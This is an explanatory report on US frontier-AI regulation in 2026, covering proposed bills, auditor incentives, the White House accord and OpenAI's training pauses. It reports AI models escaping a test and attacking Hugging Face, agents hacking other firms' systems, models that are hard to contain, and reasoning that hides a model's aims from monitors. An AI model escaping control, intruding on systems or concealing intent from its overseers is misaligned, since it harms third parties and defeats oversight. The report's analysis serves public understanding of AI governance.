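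The forum's main sanction would be to withhold the technology. Countries that accepted the rules would get dependable access to the most advanced models, and companies operating there would need regular certification to keep that access, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026). Access is a strong incentive for a country with no frontier developer, but a much weaker one for China, which builds its own models. Withholding it would also put little pressure on OpenAI, which already has the technology.

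Altman doesn't say who could stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Under OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules, outside evaluators would test models but could not block them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That is much weaker than the licensing agency Altman described to the Senate in 2023. OpenAI moved closer to his earlier position in September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) to call for compulsory national rules and shared standards for when development should stop. He also conceded that frontier developers largely set their own rules for frontier risks.

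International standards can work if national authorities enforce them. Brookings gives two examples from finance. Governments that ignore international rules against money laundering risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets, and national regulators make banks follow the Basel III rules on capital. Altman's forum would need similar regulators in each member country, so it would supplement a domestic system like Amodei's or Hassabis's, not replace it.

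### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed design is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, were working from a 269-page discussion draft on AI. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, they and four colleagues introduced its core as this separate bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

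The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws have no such requirements. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, similar to the one in Illinois.

The very largest companies would also have to hire an "independent verification organization." Unlike a compliance auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's framework and precautions were good enough. It could demand unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, and its work would cover models the company used only in-house. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone them down first.

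Each verifier would need a federal licence. To get one, it would submit a plan of its tests and methods and prove that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one would mainly risk losing its licence.

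If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its release, in-house use or development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which Commerce would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

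These penalties are much heavier than those in the state laws. In the earlier example, Alder would keep its promise to wait only if it expected another $340 million in losses. Ignoring an emergency order for 34 days would cost that much. Ordinary breaches would cost up to $1 million a day. The bill counts each day as a separate violation, while the state laws leave open whether to do so.

One weakness of the bill is that it sets no upper limit on catastrophic risk. Precautions are acceptable as long as a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if they would suffer the damage and someone else would get the benefits.

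The bill's definitions also leave gaps. A developer counts as very large only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years, so a company that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would not need a verifier. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it as training became cheaper.

### Anthropic's bill

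On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflected its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill was weaker in several respects than both the framework and Amodei's essay.

Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model. The risk would have to be imminent and meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, does not appear in the published accounts of this rule.

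The framework had proposed ways to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to companies at random, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The bill required evaluators only to register with Commerce, and it let a developer pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

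Anthropic had also written in June that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes critics including Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read another clause as preventing states from suspending a dangerous model.

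Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials little power to write rules or shut down a model. He preferred the bill's provisions on what auditors could see. He acknowledged that someone who cared about safety might still limit officials' powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked.

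Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the company's ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He noted that since June the company had added a power for courts to halt a model's in-house use and a requirement that companies report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. He said Anthropic would rewrite the clause on state laws and was still working on the problem of evaluator shopping.

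Those additions are improvements, and a company may reasonably ask Congress for less than it would like. However, Anthropic knew about evaluator shopping in June and had already published possible remedies. Leaving those remedies out of the draft made outside evaluation easier for every developer, including Anthropic.

### The designs compared

| | Federal agency (Amodei and Anthropic's framework) | Standards body (Hassabis) | International forum (Altman) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill |
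|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard?** | Congress and an agency | The body, under federal oversight | The forum | The Commerce Department | Mostly the bill itself |
| **Who chooses the tester?** | The developer, or an agency at random | Nobody, because the body runs the tests with federal agencies | Not specified | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, from a register |
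| **Who pays?** | The developer, a common fund or the government | Mostly the industry | Not specified | The developer | The developer |
| **What can the tester see?** | The most capable models and unredacted risk reports | Models, up to 30 days before release | Not specified | Records, staff and systems, including for in-house models | More than under the FRONTIER Act, in Bullock's view |
| **Who can stop a release?** | An agency, or a court at its request | Nobody at first, but later a model must pass | Nobody named | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | A federal judge, if catastrophe is imminent |
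| **Who can remove a bad tester?** | An agency, if testers need licences | Not specified | Not specified | The Commerce Department | Unclear, since testers need no licence |
| **What happens to state laws?** | They stay unless Congress passes something stronger | Not discussed | Not discussed | They lose their rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, and perhaps the power to suspend models |

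### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed, competing verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first proposed it in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, which they called "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and makes companies buy those regulators' services. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

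This is meant to get round low government pay and slow legislation. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing any single testing method into law.

Critics fear that AI developers will shop for lenient evaluators. Their usual example is credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Bullock thinks that without licensing, AI auditors would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price.

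Licensing helps only if the verifier has enough to lose. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $10 million a year from Alder and $30 million from other clients. It finds a serious problem and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alder will leave if it reports the problem, so reporting it has an expected cost of $5 million a year. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that Commerce will find out and revoke its licence, which would cost it all $40 million. The expected loss from keeping quiet is only $4 million, so it doesn't report the problem.

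If Commerce checked more often and the chance of discovery rose to 20 percent, staying silent would cost the verifier an expected $8 million, so it would report the problem. But a verifier whose only client was Alder would have just $10 million to lose, so its expected cost of silence would be only $2 million. A verifier could be in that position because very few companies would need one. If an agency assigned verifiers and Alder could not dismiss them, the verifier would lose no money by reporting the problem.

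In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a mathematical model of companies and private regulators to study the government's side of this problem. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, since companies adapt to how hard the regulators look, and regulators then have little reason to improve. They recommended paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences follows a similar logic, although Commerce can apply the rule only if it learns what the verifier missed.

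### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's environmental regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system.

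They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under the new system for two years. The others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system changed several things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than many factories had been paying.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
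4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers' figures closely.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors reported figures just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

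Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for factories in the new system than for those that chose and paid them, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than the honesty of particular auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but meaningful fall, with the dirtiest factories making most of the cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

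The experiment shows that an auditor's independence depends on who can hire and dismiss the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois's law and Anthropic's bill do, would not have fixed the old system in Gujarat, because a factory could still hire a different auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since a developer picks its own verifier. But the Act lets Commerce order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, which resembles the engineers' repeat visits. Anthropic's June framework, with random assignment and pooled pay, comes closest to the system tested in Gujarat.

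The results apply only partly to AI, because nobody can measure a model's ability to help build a weapon as directly as an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. Two honest teams might disagree about that ability, so repeat tests would expose an invented result more reliably than a lenient judgment.

Random assignment also needs several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had enough auditors for hundreds of factories, whereas few organisations can currently test a frontier model. The factories also had reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could shut them down. Duflo and her colleagues changed several things together, so a government that copied only the central fund should not expect the full effect.

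### One model under three designs

Suppose Alder plans to release a model on March 1. On February 10 an outside tester finds that 3 in 100 carefully written requests get past the model's safeguards, and that the model then gives trained biologists useful help with a dangerous virus. Alder says its monitoring would catch anyone who tried this, but the tester disagrees.

Under Amodei's proposal, the agency could block the release if it decided the risk was unacceptable, and Alder could challenge that decision in court. If the agency had to sue first, as in the framework's more cautious version, a judge would need to act within 19 days.

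During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal, the standards body could tell Alder to wait, but Alder could release the model anyway. Once the tests became compulsory, a model that failed them could not go on sale in the United States, so Alder would have to strengthen the safeguards and try again.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the urgency of the danger matters most. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce by February 13, and the Secretary could suspend the model that day. But a model that might help a biologist over several months is not obviously an imminent danger.

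If the verifier decided that it was not, the slower procedure would apply. If an earlier report had approved Alder's precautions, the verifier would have until February 17 to report that they were no longer good enough. Alder would have until February 24 to reply, and the verifier until March 3 to judge the reply. Alder could therefore release the model on March 1, before that judgment was due. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, though Commerce's regulations might.

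Anthropic's bill also requires an imminent risk and then a judge's order. Both bills are therefore better suited to a sudden emergency than to a result that worries some experts but not others, which is probably more common.

### Objections to independent regulation

Even if the arguments against company control are right, a public regulator might not do better, partly because hardly anyone is ready to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's blueprint would need, including assessors and threshold definitions, does not exist yet. Anthropic says much the same about independent evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, where most people with relevant experience have worked.

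Good pay could persuade some of them to move, as it did for INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a small outside group can do serious work if a company gives it access. For the first few years, though, an honest regulator might often have to say that it did not know whether a model was safe. Congress would need to decide whether such a model could go on sale, a question none of the five designs answers clearly.

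Delay is another concern. In the essay that proposes an FAA for AI, Amodei complains that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a medicine and that AI could overwhelm them with new ones. An AI regulator could also be slow and overwhelmed. Verification under the FRONTIER Act might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one.

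Pressure to avoid delay can also make the tests worse. In *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner said that approval before each release could easily become rushed. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models about every three months, whether or not it planned to release them. This would also cover in-house use, and a product launch would no longer depend on a single test. It would work less well for a model that became much more dangerous between assessments.

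Political misuse is harder to guard against, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models made it a more realistic worry. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders. But courts could not normally review a provisional order, so a company might lose a product for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown, before a judge looked at the case.

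The bill would also bar officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some improvised shutdowns, but officials might argue that the June letter's concern, foreign military intelligence, was a different reason. Anthropic's bill would require a judge's approval but, according to Cimino, would leave export controls in place. Its protection against political misuse would therefore not cover the method the government had used.

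Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents could be impossible to undo. This is persuasive for a model that is already escaping control, but for a disputed test result like Alder's, a few days in front of a judge would do less harm, provided the model stayed unreleased in the meantime.

The industry could capture any of these bodies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could make the final decision on emergency orders without the Under Secretary's agreement, so a developer could get its way by persuading one politician. Hassabis's board would be harder to win over in a single meeting, but it would depend on the industry's money. Publishing verifiers' reports, as the FRONTIER Act requires in redacted form, would at least let outsiders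 notice when a regulator ignored a warning.

### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it, and it had gone no further by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Sources interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Opponents blocked a Senate AI bill on September 29. In mid-October, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) listed the three senators' draft among the competing proposals. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law when it broke for the November elections.

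Supporters of regulation disagreed about whether to hurry. Lehane wanted Congress to pass a law before the session ended, even an imperfect one, and said OpenAI would back state laws in the meantime. Mowshowitz feared that the outgoing Congress would override state laws and offer little enforcement in return. He expected the next Congress to accept a stronger law.

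## September to December 2026: the White House accord and its first deadlines

While Congress argued over bills, six companies signed a new set of promises with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an outside auditor check the monitoring, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies accepted some, the first of which is December 31.

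### Incidents and calls to slow down

OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July after escaping from a test. Common Dreams (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed further incidents by late September. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those may turn out to be trivial, since the figure covers everything the two companies were still looking into, but some were serious. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* cites a Reuters report that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at both developers had hacked into other companies' systems.

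Some company leaders started to talk about slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but adds that the rivals might not agree. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown for some time. A petition asking the US government to pace AI development collected 1,386 signatures. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed it, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 percent of everyone working at the frontier developers.

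Other leaders disagreed. *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, an article on the Vietnamese news site 24h, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected calls for a pause, and that Mark Zuckerberg thought each developer should set its own pace. On September 14, Trump dismissed the fears as the latest hoax. Vice President Vance suspected that the companies calling for rules stood to profit from them. Both camps could sign the accord two weeks later because it sets no pace for AI development.

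### The one-page text

The document's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
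2. **An internal team.** Its job is to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** It oversees the teams that run the controls, receives the reports of the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

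The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The text ends with the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Banks and listed companies have long used the same arrangement, in which managers run the controls, other people test them and the board hears the results. Applying it to training was useful because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But the accord has no thresholds for dangerous abilities, and it omits the 2024 Seoul commitment to hold back a model that the company cannot make safe enough. Signatories must fix the problems they find, but the text does not clearly require them to stop training or delay a release until they have done so.

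AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, already had to get an outside review of its compliance with its own policy about once a year. The accord probably means more change for xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and for Nvidia, whose safety framework had no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no conditions for halting deployment.

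### Who signed it and who wrote it

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, though both had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

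Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD also attended without signing, as did Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* reports that Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and Hock Tan of Broadcom did the same. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter more because both companies develop models, while these others mostly sell chips, software or security products.

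Zuckerberg seems to have written the first draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, five days before the signing. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) gives more of her account. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and discussed AI regulation with him. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main developers could all accept, and sent the other executives a draft before the lunch. Huang helped persuade them.

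Five people who knew about the meeting confirmed this account to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

About six weeks earlier, Zuckerberg and Trump had spoken by phone about a different plan, for a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Accounts of the call differ slightly. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach but did not ask him to drop the plan. The 24h article, citing Politico, says Zuckerberg opposed it.

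On either account, an executive who had doubts about a regulator later drafted an agreement without one. This is a clear case of the agenda-setting that policy experts had described in interviews two years earlier, since the people at the lunch were discussing his draft rather than the FINRA plan. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the regulator plan was still under consideration in early September, nobody has shown that the accord replaced it, and Zuckerberg needed the agreement of rivals such as Amodei, who had publicly asked for much stronger rules.

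### What the accord leaves out

An article in the National Law Review listed gaps in the accord. The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or what to report. Each company picks its own auditor and does not have to publish the findings. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds something serious.

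A short voluntary agreement could hardly settle all of this, as the article acknowledges, but the omissions make each other worse. Suppose the auditor of Alder, the invented developer in earlier examples, discovers that the company's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to reach the internet, and tells the board committee. If the committee accepts the problem, Alder's customers and the government may never hear about it, and Alder can replace the auditor the following year. The audit has made it more likely that someone detects the fault, but only people inside the company can act on it.

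The committee's power also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who try to overrule him. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has more substantial power because it can halt a release.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he had in mind a committee of about ten people to oversee it. On the same day he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Leung's case for company leadership relied on companies expecting the government to step in, because they have less reason to police themselves if they don't. But Trump's administration had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, so signatories could not safely assume he would not intervene.

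### How people judged it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord its most detailed defence. Cato liked that companies may choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. It expected audits to find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone got hurt and, if something did go wrong, to help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thought the Federal Trade Commission could punish a signatory that broke its public promises. This is partly right, but deception law covers false statements much better than it covers promises that a company fails to keep or openly drops.

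Even Cato had several complaints. A new developer that never signed could ignore the accord unless courts came to treat it as the normal standard of care, and waiting for that could delay the accord's adoption. Smaller companies had no say in rules that might later bind them. Because the text does not set out what the government may do, officials could punish a company largely as they liked. Cato asked whether a good audit would protect a developer from legal action, or whether the developer might still lose its product to export controls, as Anthropic had. A company that does not know what it will gain by complying has less reason to spend money on it.

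Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Robin Jia, who teaches at the same university, was wary of relying so much on self-policing and said the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

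Democrats in Congress were blunter. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke objected to another closed-door meeting, as Common Dreams reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei had just signed, but he was restrained, telling reporters that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

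The National Law Review article said the accord might matter more as a model for legislation than as an agreement. Congress could make the audits compulsory and have regulators set standards for the auditors' independence and methods. That is plausible, but opponents of California's SB 1047 had used the 2023 commitments to argue against a binding law.

### The dates agreed on December 3

By mid-October the administration had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, who also runs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs. The accord gives Ferguson no powers, but his agency was already investigating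 several signatories and can demand documents from them.

On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's wording, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. The last column of the table below suggests what an outsider would need to see.

| Deadline | What each company will do | Evidence that it has done so |
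|---|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head, whom the team reports to, and a document giving it access to the models and the power to get problems fixed |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the date of the contract, what the auditor may examine and who can end the contract |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | A public document listing the controls, with a date for each |
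| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves, with proof that they were in force by that date |
| **January 31, 2027** | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The date of the meeting, the members and their ties to the company, and a summary of what they reviewed |

The roadmap will be the easiest to check because the companies have to announce it. The team may be the hardest because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have people who monitor their models, and any of them could rename an existing group. New staff or new powers after September 29 would be a better sign of change than a new name.

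The White House described the January standards as internal, so the companies may not publish them. If they don't, outsiders could still ask the auditor to confirm that the standards exist and are specific enough for a company to fail them. For example, a rule that the company must review within an hour every attempt by a model to reach the internet would be much easier to test than a rule that monitoring must be "appropriate", which would be almost impossible to break.

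The board meeting is the companies' least firm commitment, since a company whose committee first met in March could say it had aimed for January. The dates are also in an awkward order, because auditors hired on December 31 would have no agreed standards to test against for another month. If the committee met on January 31, the auditors would have had 31 days to examine very complex software, and they have no deadline for finishing. The first review will therefore probably rest mostly on what the company's own staff tell the directors.

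If Alder had signed the accord, it could meet every deadline without becoming any safer. It could rename its monitoring group, hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review with no end date, publish a roadmap of distant targets, write two pages of loose standards and hold a one-hour board meeting. A conscientious company could take the same five steps and build something close to what the FRONTIER Act would require. Observers will be able to distinguish between such companies only if the companies publish more than the accord requires, or if the task force asks for the contracts and standards and reports what it finds.

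### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work, a more costly step than anything in the accord. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it restart. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

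In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause, the attack and early signs that its model Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks and continued with smaller ones to gather evidence.

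OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1. Brockman signed the accord during this pause, a day after OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a signature, since OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop at the same time. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much OpenAI gave up, because a company can sometimes use chips that are not training a model to serve customers, and OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

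The company has since turned some of this into rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one for suspicious behaviour during training. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting it, and staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

The monitors work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. As Fortune notes, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

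In September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

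OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the reviews in force by November. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the weak points. The reviews go further than the accord, because a model that fails one is held back. But OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal safety advisers and overseen by the board committee, which does not guarantee that anyone outside the team in charge will check a particular decision.

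### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the time Brockman signed the promise to work with an outside evaluator. They and OpenAI disagree about the reasons, and part of the dispute concerns their contact with METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

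OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him in person he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

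Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Wang thought remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

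OpenAI replied at length on October 9, in a note printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed with the three that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks.

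Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers know only what the company told them. Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this mainly reflects how little they trusted OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document he was not supposed to, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

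Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make external audits less effective. Auditors learn a lot from engineers who explain which records are missing and which tests were too easy, and engineers who fear for their jobs will say less. State whistleblower laws would help only a little, since they do not cover a conversation with METR. A signatory could reduce the problem by specifying in the auditor's contract what staff may share, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows those terms. The contracts due by December 31 are a good opportunity to do this, though the accord does not require it.

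### Doubts among staff

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found some of them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

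OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January.

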